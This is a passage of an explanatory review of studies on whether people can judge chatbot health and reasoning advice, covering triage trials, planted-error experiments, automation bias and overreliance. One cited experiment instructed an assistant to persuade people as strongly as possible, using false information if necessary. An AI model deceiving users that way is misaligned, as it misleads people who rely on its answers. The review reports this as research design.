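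None of the chatbot groups differed detectably from the control group. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were. GPT-4o users leaned slightly towards more urgent care than the control group did, but not by a statistically significant amount.

*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 earlier studies and found accuracies of 57.8% to 76.0% for LLMs and 47.3% to 62.4% for lay people. The Oxford figures fall just below both ranges. One likely reason is the five-point scale, since an exact match is harder with five options than with the three that some other studies use.

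Chatbot users named fewer relevant conditions than the control group but chose care equally well. Both can be true because different conditions can require the same care. For example, someone who mistakes a clot in the lung for a heart attack will still call an ambulance. A wrong diagnosis does harm here mainly when it changes what the person does.

The researchers counted the conditions mentioned in the conversations, but not the advice about whether and where to seek care. We therefore can't tell from the published results whether participants ignored correct advice of this kind or never received it.

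### Did participants pick out the right suggestions?

In the Oxford trial, the mixture of right and wrong suggestions arose by itself. On average, a chatbot suggested 2.21 possible conditions in each conversation, and 34.0% of them were on the doctors' list. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right. These percentages measure precision, the share of the items on a list that are correct. Multiplying them by the number of conditions gives approximate counts of right and wrong ones:

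| Per 100 conversations | Right | Wrong | Total | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions the chatbot suggested | 75 | 146 | 221 | 34.0% |
| Conditions participants listed | 51 | 82 | 133 | 38.7% |
| The same number picked at random from the suggestions | 45 | 88 | 133 | 34.0% |

A random pick would have produced about 45 correct conditions per 100 conversations. Participants produced about 51, so any judgement they applied added about six. The 95% confidence intervals for the two precision figures are close but do not overlap (32.3% to 35.9% for the chatbots and 36.3% to 41.4% for the participants), which suggests a real but small difference.

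Another result in the same paper casts doubt on even this advantage. Bean and colleagues report the average number of relevant conditions per response for each of the three chatbot groups, and together these averages give about 0.44, or 44 per 100 responses instead of 51. That would put the participants' precision at 33%, no better than a random pick. The two counts probably differ because the researchers used one method to match answers to the doctors' list and another to extract conditions from text.

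The random benchmark is only approximate, because it ignores differences between conversations. Suppose one chatbot suggests a single condition, which is correct, and another suggests four, only one of them correct. Two of the five suggestions are correct, a precision of 40%. But users who each picked one condition at random from their own list would be right 62.5% of the time on average, because the first user would always be right. If shorter lists were more accurate in the trial, picking one condition at random from each conversation would have been right more than 34.0% of the time, and the participants' 38.7% might be no improvement on that.

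Participants could also list conditions that the chatbot had never mentioned, so some of their answers, both right and wrong, may have come from their own knowledge. If every listed condition had come from the chatbot, participants would have kept about 68% of the right suggestions and 56% of the wrong ones, a discrimination of about 0.1. With the lower count of 44 right conditions, discrimination would be about zero. A proper figure would require matching each answer to its own conversation, which others could do because the researchers have published the conversations.

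"Wrong" here means only that none of the four doctors had listed the condition. A suggestion could be reasonable and still fail the test.

### What the conversations looked like

To see how conversations failed, the researchers read 30 of them, one chosen at random for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the information the chatbot needed. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked, and the other nine never did. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that in one gallstones case, the participant described an hour of severe stomach pain but left out details such as its location and frequency, and the chatbot suggested indigestion.

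The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, the chatbot first answered correctly, then added incorrect suggestions after the participant supplied more details. In two others, it gave too much weight to a single term in the message, "pre-eclampsia" or "Saudi Arabia", that was not central to the scenario. One chatbot recommended both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number, neither of which would help a patient in the UK.

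In two conversations about the brain haemorrhage, both with GPT-4o, participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o correctly told one to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first participant had said that the headache came on suddenly. The New Zealand statistics blog StatsChat (2026) points out that sudden onset is a sign of a very serious event. But a stiff neck is another such sign, and both participants had mentioned it.

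Some participants dealt with errors successfully. In a conversation about the kidney stone, Llama 3 at first misinterpreted the symptoms, but the participant redirected it and reached a correct conclusion. Another participant seems to have withheld some symptoms on purpose, then used them to test the chatbot's suggestions. Several others limited the chatbot's help by asking mainly closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which tends to get an answer only about stress. Two seem to have judged the chatbot as they would a person, and one of them said it had seemed confident.

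The 30 conversations are a small sample of the 1,800 that participants had with a chatbot. They show that people without medical training can recover from an error, but not how often they do. The researchers also recorded whether each participant followed the chatbot's recommendation, but their article doesn't report how many did.

### Missing information or poor selection?

The results have two main rival explanations. Participants may have failed to pick out the good suggestions, or the chatbots may have lacked the facts to make good suggestions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) supports the second explanation. It argues that tests of medical chatbots start from well-described cases and so skip the step where a patient turns a vague, minimised or misframed worry into a usable description. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) likewise attributes the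 fall in accuracy in the Oxford trial largely to non-experts omitting or misrepresenting information.

The trial's figures don't support the word "largely". Missing information can explain why chatbots named a relevant condition less often in conversations than in direct tests. But the larger drop came afterwards, among participants whose chatbot had already named a relevant condition.

Missing information could still help explain why participants left out correct conditions that the chatbot had mentioned. A chatbot that hasn't been told that a headache began suddenly may put migraine first and mention a haemorrhage only as a remote possibility. A participant who then writes down "migraine" misses the right condition but follows the chatbot's emphasis. Checking only whether a conversation mentions a condition doesn't measure how likely the chatbot made it seem.

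A German trial avoided the problem of missing information by having researchers consult the chatbot themselves. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (*Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, 2025) used 27 case descriptions that patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. They gave ChatGPT each full description and entered the symptoms into Ada, a symptom-checking app. In March 2024, 600 lay people each read one case and chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. The participants then saw the answer from ChatGPT or Ada and chose again.

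ChatGPT's answers made no overall difference to participants' accuracy, which was 54.8% before they saw the answer and 54.2% afterwards. With Ada, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. So automated advice can improve people's decisions, but giving ChatGPT the whole case was not enough to achieve this.

Besides poor selection, another possible reason is that ChatGPT's advice was too cautious and some people followed it. That would fit the pattern in people's choices. Of the 299 people who saw ChatGPT's answers, 83% kept their original choice, 13% moved to more urgent care and 4% to less urgent care. Among cases that people could safely have treated themselves, the share of correct choices fell from 16.3% to 8.1% with ChatGPT, but rose from 13.1% to 36.9% with Ada. In separate interviews with 24 people who used the tools themselves, some who saw conflicting or alarming possibilities said they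 would see a doctor quickly because they couldn't resolve the matter on their own.

The German paper also reports how often people followed right and wrong advice, which would be directly relevant to selection, but its numbers conflict. It reports that 38 people switched to the right answer after correct advice from ChatGPT and 14 abandoned the right answer after incorrect advice. That makes 52 changes, but only 50 people in the ChatGPT group changed their answer. A net gain of 24 right answers would also have raised accuracy by eight percentage points, but accuracy did not rise.

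The best evidence that missing information matters comes from people with real symptoms. Breda and colleagues, most of them at Google, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Among participants who reported a diagnosis from a health professional, these four versions included it in their top five suggestions about 75% of the time and were on average 27.6% more accurate than the user-led version.

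Better questions therefore put the right condition on the list more often, but the user still has to work out which one it is. If a person has only one of the five conditions on a list, the list's precision is 20%. The study scored the chatbot's list rather than what participants concluded from it, so it did not test the second step of the Oxford trial.

A third possibility is that the right advice is present but hard to act on. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that advise patients on urgency, describes answers that mix self-care tips, emergency warnings and follow-up questions. These may all be medically relevant, but the reader can't easily tell what to do now. Such an answer would count as containing correct information even if the reader stayed at home when they should have gone to hospital.

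### Exams and simulated patients

Tests with real people are slow and expensive, so developers often rely on exam questions or simulated patients. Bean and colleagues checked whether either method would have predicted their results.

The researchers tested each model on 236 questions about the conditions in the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing exam questions. They compared each model's score on a topic with the results of the people who had used that model for the matching scenario. The models scored higher than their users in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing care. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. Exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with users' results, so they did not indicate which scenarios people would find difficult. However, some topics had so few questions that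 noise in the scores would hide a modest correlation. Tinnitus had only six, so a single question moved the score by 17 percentage points.

For the simulation, the researchers told GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge and to consult one of the three models about a scenario. They ran 300 of these conversations. The simulated patients chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for human participants.

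The simulated patients were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right disposition either every time or never. For dispositions, a ten-point difference between scenarios in the simulation went with a difference of only about two to three points among real users (regression coefficients of 0.20 to 0.33). For naming conditions, the coefficients were zero or slightly negative.

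The simulation may help explain the first loss of information. An LLM playing the patient named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, compared with 94.9% when the models were given the full case. Accuracy apparently falls when one party has the facts and the other has the medical knowledge, even if neither is human. The simulated patient was also instructed to use lay language and keep its messages reasonably short, which may have contributed to the drop.

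### How far the findings reach

Public statements about the trial have sometimes gone further than its results. On their project page, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement than with chatbots. The control group did name more relevant conditions, but it was no better at choosing care, and the trial had no group that relied on judgement alone. StatsChat describes the control group as unaided lay people, although most of them had looked things up. The trial shows that the chatbots of 2024 were no improvement on what people already did, but it can't show whether they were better than no help at all.

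The University of Oxford warned in its statement that asking a chatbot about symptoms can be dangerous. GPT-4o's recommendation of a dark room for a brain haemorrhage supports this, as does the finding on red-flag conditions. But participants who used other sources also underestimated the urgency of their cases, and were no more likely than chatbot users to choose the right care. Adam Mahdi, a co-author, said in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. His explanation fits the results on identifying conditions better than those on judging urgency, because the models working alone misjudged urgency more than 40% of the time.

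The written scenarios could have made the task easier or harder than real life. Participants had all the relevant facts in front of them, whereas a patient may not notice a symptom or think to mention it. But if a chatbot asks exactly where it hurts, a patient can answer from experience, while a participant had only the text. Participants also had no pain or fear and received a flat £2.25, so they had little reason to check an answer that a worried person might have looked up elsewhere.

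The statistical tests treated the 600 responses in each group as independent, although most participants gave two responses. This makes the results look somewhat more certain than they are. The gap in naming conditions is probably large enough to remain significant after a correction, and the difference in dispositions was not significant even without one.

The age of the models matters more for some results than for others. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are far behind the chatbots that people use in late 2026, and newer models may judge urgency much better. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and the NHS 111 online symptom checker on ten cases in September 2025. Of the 30 results, 27 had the right level of urgency, so the two chatbots made at most three errors between them. The cases included several textbook emergencies, such as a stroke,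 and no patients took part. But the Oxford models already named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, so more medical knowledge could add little. To help users identify a relevant condition, newer models would have to improve the conversation itself, by getting more facts from users or by making the right suggestion stand out.

No published trial seems to have repeated the Oxford comparison with newer models. Several recent studies involve real users but measure other outcomes. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compares a basic chatbot with two versions of an AI tool that helps people prepare for a medical appointment. The researchers offered them to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health app. Users of the preparation tools more often reported feeling ready for the appointment and confident about what to ask, but the researchers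 did not test whether they made better decisions. Satisfaction is a poor substitute for such a test, since GPT-4o users in the Oxford trial were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend LLMs for medical purposes, even though they had named fewer relevant conditions.

Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* describes a study at a Boston clinic in which 98 patients talked to a chatbot up to five days before an appointment. The chatbot's suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of the cases. Doctors monitored the conversations in real time, a safeguard that people using chatbots at home don't have. The result also doesn't show what patients chose to do after getting the suggestions.

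The trial most similar to the Oxford one took place in China. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* (2025), a registered trial led by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. According to the listing by the software company Veeva, the trial compares people using the chatbot DeepSeek with people using a search engine. It also compares participants' decisions with the guesses they made before getting any help, which would show how far the chatbot changed their minds. The results do not appear to have been published.

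## Can people find the wrong part of an answer?

People catch some errors in a chatbot's answer but miss many. In most experiments, they accepted correct advice only a little more often than incorrect advice. They did better when they knew the subject, or when they learned after each question whether they had been right. The Oxford trial could not cleanly test how well people spot errors, because its researchers did not control which of the chatbots' suggestions were wrong. Other researchers have controlled the errors by making either one part of a correct answer or the whole answer wrong.

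### One error in a sound answer

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 24 professionals 15 critical-thinking questions, each with an answer from ChatGPT (running on GPT-5) that reasoned step by step and ended in a yes or no. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers changed the conclusion but left the reasoning intact. Participants had to decide whether each answer was correct, but did not have to solve the problems themselves.

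One question was about the statement that any country that dictates public opinion by law cannot be a democracy. People had to decide whether it assumes that free speech has not always been important to democracy. ChatGPT's answer was that the statement is about the present and implies nothing about history, so the assumption isn't necessary. A spoiled answer of this kind would keep the reasoning but conclude that the assumption is necessary. A reader could find this error without outside knowledge by checking the last line against the lines before it.

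Participants usually accepted the error. They judged the flawed answers correctly an estimated 25% of the time when the answers were short, 54% when they were medium-length and 31% when they were long. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets. In the discrimination measure, accepting an answer counts as following it.

| Length of answer | Flawed answers judged correctly | Sound answers judged correctly | Discrimination |
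|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% (53–85%) | −0.04 |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% (72–88%) | 0.35 |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% (54–93%) | 0.10 |

With short answers, participants did not separate sound from flawed at all. They accepted about three-quarters of both.

The differences between lengths are much less certain. The intervals for flawed answers are 30 to 35 percentage points wide, and the one for medium answers overlaps both of the others. Only seven answers were flawed, two or three at each length, so a single easy-to-spot error in a medium answer could have produced the apparent advantage. The researchers also did not write short, medium and long versions of the same answer, so differences between the questions could also explain the result. The longest answer had only 150 words, well under half the length of the ChatGPT health answers that Pu and colleagues audited.

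Some participants noticed the contradiction. One wrote that the breakdown seemed fine but that there was "a switch at the end". Others trusted the steps but still accepted the conclusion.

In an early study, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) examined errors that ChatGPT made by itself when giving programming advice. They put 517 questions from the forum Stack Overflow to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They marked the answers sentence by sentence and found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. They then asked 12 programmers to compare some of ChatGPT's answers with answers by people. The programmers overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time and preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time.

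The study is mainly of historical interest, since today's models make far fewer programming errors. It had only 12 participants. The 39% figure is the rate at which the programmers missed errors, and we can't tell from it how well they distinguished faulty answers from sound ones without also knowing how often they found fault with sound answers.

A long list may also contain only a few errors. In *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, Huang and Hong showed 15 young adults ChatGPT's true-or-false verdicts on 30 statements about Alzheimer's disease. They made two of the verdicts wrong and left the other 28 right. Each verdict was wholly right or wholly wrong, but the set resembled a long answer with two wrong claims.

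On average, participants accepted 19.6 of the 28 right verdicts (70%) and one of the two wrong ones (50%), a discrimination of 0.2. They then judged the same verdicts again with ten Google results beside each one, and accepted 77% of the right verdicts and about 73% of the wrong ones, a discrimination of 0.04. They spent about twice as long on each item the second time (82 seconds instead of 39), but seem to have become more accepting without getting better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Two wrong verdicts are too few for a firm conclusion, and the rise in accepted errors was just short of statistical significance. Participants who followed the links further accepted fewer wrong verdicts.

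### Answers that are wrong as a whole

In the largest set of experiments on this question, Shaw and Nave (2026, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*) gave people advice that was either entirely right or entirely wrong. They used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

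Participants answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting one, with a short rationale each time. Shaw and Nave call accepting the chatbot's answers uncritically "cognitive surrender".

Their first study had 359 participants, of whom 238 had access to the chatbot. They opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Discrimination was therefore 0.927 − 0.798, or about 0.13. Two further studies, with 485 and 450 participants, added a time limit and rewards:

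| Study and condition | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.13 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.06 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.05 |
| Study 3, no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.08 |
| Study 3, reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 0.35 |

All of these rates count only the puzzles on which a participant opened the chatbot.

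Participants followed wrong advice 80% of the time, but that figure overstates the harm because many would have given the tempting answer anyway. People without a chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right, while those with a chatbot got 31.5% right when its advice was wrong, a fall of 14.3 points. That average includes the 47% of puzzles on which they never opened the chatbot. If an unopened chatbot makes no difference, the whole fall comes from the other 53%, where it is 14.3/0.528, or about 27 points. So in roughly 27 of every 100 cases where people opened the chatbot, wrong advice replaced an answer that would have been right. In most of the other cases where they followed the advice, it matched a mistake they would have made without it.

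The time limit in Study 2 lowered accuracy, but its effect on discrimination could be due to chance. The combination of rewards and feedback in Study 3 had a clearer effect. Participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the group without rewards or feedback, and followed correct advice slightly more often. This is a gain in discrimination, because participants who had only become more suspicious would have rejected more correct advice too. Participants received the rewards and feedback together, so it isn't possible to tell which of them mattered.

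Another set of experiments suggests that feedback helps people recognize wrong advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss questions about physics, probability and logic with an LLM. When people learned the correct answers as they went along, they adopted the view of a consistently correct assistant 67% of the time and that of a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they adopted the correct assistant's view 38% of the time and the wrong one's 48%, and they did not notice when all the advice they received was false.

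Feedback taught people about the assistant, but it did not make them good at judging a new argument. In the first experiment, 123 students each had five conversations with GPT-4.5 and saw the right answer after each one. In the last conversation, the assistant always disagreed with the student and was right about half the time. Students switched to its answer 82% of the time when it was wrong and 76% of the time when it was right, a difference that could be due to chance. Students whose assistant had been wrong in all four earlier conversations still switched 61% of the time. Across all students, accuracy on the last question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

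Two features of the design made the assistant unusually hard to resist. The last question was one the student had little confidence about (21 on average, on a scale of 0 to 100), and the researchers had told the assistant to be as persuasive as possible, using false information if necessary. An ordinary chatbot that makes a mistake isn't designed to argue for it like that.

### When nearly all the advice is wrong

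*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some could see advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that almost always got these questions wrong. Everyone could decline to answer, so those who saw advice had a third option besides accepting it or giving their own answer. The researchers chose the questions because this model got them wrong, and stronger models such as GPT-5.5 got most of them right much of the time, so the results don't show how often chatbots are wrong.

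With no money at stake, participants without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and those with AI answered 9.2% correctly. Depending on the experiment, participants declined to answer 17% to 44% of the questions without AI and 1% to 6% with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average on a scale of 0 to 100 was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

The share of correct answers fell by 18 percentage points from 27.5%. Turning "I don't know" into wrong answers would not have changed that share, so the advice must also have replaced correct answers that people knew or would have guessed.

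Financial incentives helped a little. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. With these incentives, participants with AI consulted it less often where they had the choice, and their share of correct answers rose by 5 to 7 percentage points. But they still rarely declined. In the third study, which reminded participants of the payments before every question, those with AI got 16% of questions right, declined 8% and got 76% wrong, losing an average of 6 cents a question. Those without AI got 27% right, declined 41% and got 32% wrong, losing an average of half a cent. The results were similar when the advice appeared automatically instead of on request.

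These experiments measure overreliance but not whether people can tell good advice from bad, because almost none of the advice was correct. A person who trusts chatbots because they are usually right would look the same here as one who never checks anything. The most relevant result for partly correct answers may be that "I don't know" responses disappeared. A user who can't tell whether one of five recommendations is sound could hold off on that one and ask a pharmacist, but only if they notice that they don't know.

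### Does expertise help?

Doctors find some of the errors in medical answers, but even doctors with training in AI miss many. Doctors should find these errors more easily than members of the public, because they can compare the answer with what they know.

A randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians could see the original recommendations, and the other half could see a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

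The physicians with the flawed set scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with the original set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians with the flawed set put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

These averages include the three cases with sound recommendations. If both groups did equally well on those, the whole difference comes from the other three, where the misled group would have scored about 62%, about 23 points below the other group. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians never saw the planted errors.

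Experience appears to affect how well doctors resist wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
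|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost identically when the suggestions were correct. Differences in their ability to judge a mammogram independently showed only when the suggestions were wrong, and even the most experienced radiologists then got more than half of the mammograms wrong. The suggestion was a single category rather than a chatbot's explanation, so the numbers may not carry over to LLMs, but less experienced people are probably still more likely to follow wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with incorrect AI output.

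Physicians did better in an experiment where they had to answer before seeing the LLM's advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer multiple-choice questions, then showed them an LLM's answer with its sources and let them revise. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and the LLM was right, the physician switched to the right answer in 64.3% of cases. Physicians also gave up a right answer in 35.4% of the cases where the LLM was wrong.

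Subtracting 35.4% from 64.3% gives 0.29, more than twice the discrimination in Shaw and Nave's first study. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because Chanda and colleagues counted only cases in which the advice could change the result, while Shaw and Nave also counted people who agreed with the chatbot all along.

Physicians were much more likely to keep their own correct answer when they thought no source supported the LLM's wrong one. They kept it in 23 of 25 such cases, but in only 8 of 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the wrong answer. The researchers did not assign good and bad sources at random, so the wrong answers that seemed supported may also have been more plausible in other ways.

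### A trial in which students did much better with a chatbot

The results of a German trial appear to contradict those of the trial in Pakistan. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, randomly assigned 68 medical students to diagnose three cases with or without ChatGPT-4o. Both groups could also use books and websites. Students with ChatGPT named the right diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the others.

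Results differed greatly across the three cases. In the first, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels called granulomatosis with polyangiitis, 85.3% of the students with ChatGPT were right and none of the students without it were. In the third, lupus, the totals imply that 32 of 34 students with ChatGPT were right, compared with 14 of 34 without. Across these two cases, ChatGPT's first suggestion was right in 67 of 68 answers.

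The second case was a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis whose symptoms had begun four months earlier. ChatGPT put the right diagnosis first for only 6 of the 34 students. For 23 it suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a disease that by definition begins before the age of 16. Before consulting ChatGPT, 25 students had chosen the right diagnosis and one had chosen the juvenile disease. Afterwards, 18 chose the right diagnosis and 13 chose the juvenile disease.

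Two students who saw that suggestion asked ChatGPT about the age limit for the juvenile disease and then kept their original, correct diagnosis. They knew enough rheumatology to doubt one detail and ask about it, which didn't require knowing more than ChatGPT.

The list format gave the other students little help. ChatGPT offered five possible diagnoses each time, but over the whole trial the right one came first in 71.6% of cases and appeared anywhere on the list in only 72.5%. When the first suggestion was wrong, the others almost always were too, so students could rarely find the right diagnosis on the list and had to come up with it themselves.

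Roemer and colleagues counted overreliance on 8 of 29 wrong suggestions and underreliance on 8 of 73 right ones. Subtracting both rates from 1 gives a discrimination of 0.61, the highest in any of these experiments. That figure is probably too high, because 13 students chose the juvenile disease as their final diagnosis, which suggests that the count of eight includes only those who abandoned a correct diagnosis. Counting all 13 would lower discrimination to about 0.44.

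### Why both trials can be right

The German trial compared people who had a chatbot with people who had none, and it shows that mostly correct advice can be better than no advice. The Pakistani trial shows that advice with planted errors is worse than the same chatbot's unaltered advice. Because no group in that trial worked without a chatbot, the physicians who received the flawed advice might still have done better than they would have done alone.

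The share of wrong advice also differed. ChatGPT's first suggestion was wrong in 28% of cases in Germany, while the researchers in Pakistan spoiled half of the recommendations. The overall effect of a chatbot on accuracy depends on this share and on how people respond to each kind of advice. If q is the share of advice that is right, G the gain in accuracy when it is right and L the loss when it is wrong, then:

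Net effect = qG − (1 − q)L

In Shaw and Nave's first study, G was 25.2 percentage points (from 45.8% to 71.0%) and L was 14.3. The net effect is zero when q = 14.3/(25.2 + 14.3), or about 36%. Participants would therefore have been about as accurate with a chatbot that was wrong on nearly two-thirds of the puzzles as with no chatbot, even though they hardly separated its good advice from its bad. This is because they got more than half of the puzzles wrong on their own, so good advice could help them more than bad advice could hurt them.

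The German students with ChatGPT made 47 more correct diagnoses than those without it on the two cases where it was nearly always right, and one fewer on the case where it was usually wrong. The average over the three cases shows a large benefit, but a patient with the illness ChatGPT usually got wrong would have been better off with the same students before they opened it.

Like any accuracy score, the formula ignores how much harm each error does.

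### Experts also reject good advice

People who know a subject may keep their own wrong answer when the chatbot has a better one. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six cases. Those with access to an LLM scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access evidently didn't use much of the good advice it could give, though some may never have received that advice because they asked poor questions.

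Later trials found more benefit. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues found that an AI's opinion improved physicians' diagnoses whether they saw it before or after forming their own. But physicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. They can outperform it only if they correct more of its errors than they add.

The German students managed this. They made 79 correct diagnoses out of 102, compared with 73 for ChatGPT's first suggestions. They were right 12 more times than ChatGPT on the arthritis case and six fewer times on the other two cases combined. They were no better than ChatGPT at rheumatology in general, but the case it usually got wrong happened to be one that most of them could already solve.

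### Trust, thinking style and experience with AI

In Shaw and Nave's first study, participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice once they had opened the chatbot (an odds ratio of about 3.5 on standardised scores). In the second study, trust predicted following the chatbot's advice in general. Greater trust should therefore raise overreliance and lower underreliance, without necessarily changing how well a person tells good advice from bad.

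In the first study, participants who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test followed wrong advice less often. In the second, which analysed right and wrong advice together, there was no detectable link between scores and following advice. This is roughly what one would expect if reasoning ability helps people tell right advice from wrong, rather than making them more sceptical of all advice.

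People who scored high on need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, did better on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, but this seems to be mainly because they opened it less. Once they had read its advice, they followed it about as often as anyone else. Jones and colleagues, however, required participants to talk to the assistant and found that those with a high need for cognition resisted persuasion best. Researchers can't assign any of these traits at random, so differences in education or subject knowledge may explain part of the pattern.

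Experience with AI doesn't guarantee that people will find its errors. All 34 students in the German trial's ChatGPT group had used an LLM before, and more than a third of them still settled on the juvenile disease. In the Pakistan trial, a large effect remained even though all the physicians had been trained to evaluate AI output. The trial can't show how much the training helped, because it included no untrained physicians. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that LLM support may bring larger benefits when physicians also receive AI training. Those benefits could come from asking better questions or using the LLM more often, as well as from catching more errors.

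For the public, the equivalent of medical training is health literacy, the ability to find, understand and use health information. It should help readers in the way that knowing about an age limit helped the two students, by giving them a fact to check the answer against. But people may feel able to judge an answer when they are not. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) surveyed 546 adults in China who had used AI to interpret symptoms. Those who rated the AI's explanations more highly also reported that it helped them judge how serious their symptoms were. Ding and Wang did not check whether these judgements were right, and people who had accepted a convincing error might have given the same replies.

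Confidence is an uncertain guide to whether an answer is right, even for people with some expertise. Before the German students consulted ChatGPT, the more confident ones were more often right. Afterwards, their average confidence had risen from 5.2 to 7.0 out of 10, but it no longer predicted who was right. In Shaw and Nave's third study, confidence was still weakly linked to accuracy among participants with access to the chatbot. Ten extra points of confidence out of 100 were associated with 22% higher odds of a correct answer. But on average, these participants were just as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

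## Why is the wrong part hard to see?

A wrong recommendation is hard to notice when it resembles the right one and appears among sound advice. People miss such errors even when they know the correct answer, and paying them to be careful helps only a little. Asking them to judge each statement separately seems to help more, though they still miss many errors. Most of this evidence comes from trick questions, stories and drug advertisements. Studies with chatbots show people taking shortcuts consistent with several of these explanations, but few of them isolate a cause.

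### Errors that almost fit

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people say "two", even though most of them know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this mistake the Moses illusion, which Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated in 1981. They told participants that some questions might be faulty, but participants still gave the expected answer to 52.3% of the faulty ones, according to *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020).

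The illusion depends on how close in meaning the wrong word is to the right one. It disappeared when Erickson and Mattson replaced Moses with Nixon. *The Moses illusion* describes the leading explanation, which is that readers first compare a sentence roughly with what they know, then inspect a word carefully only if something seems off. Moses passes the rough comparison because, like Noah, he is an Old Testament figure who received commands from God involving water.

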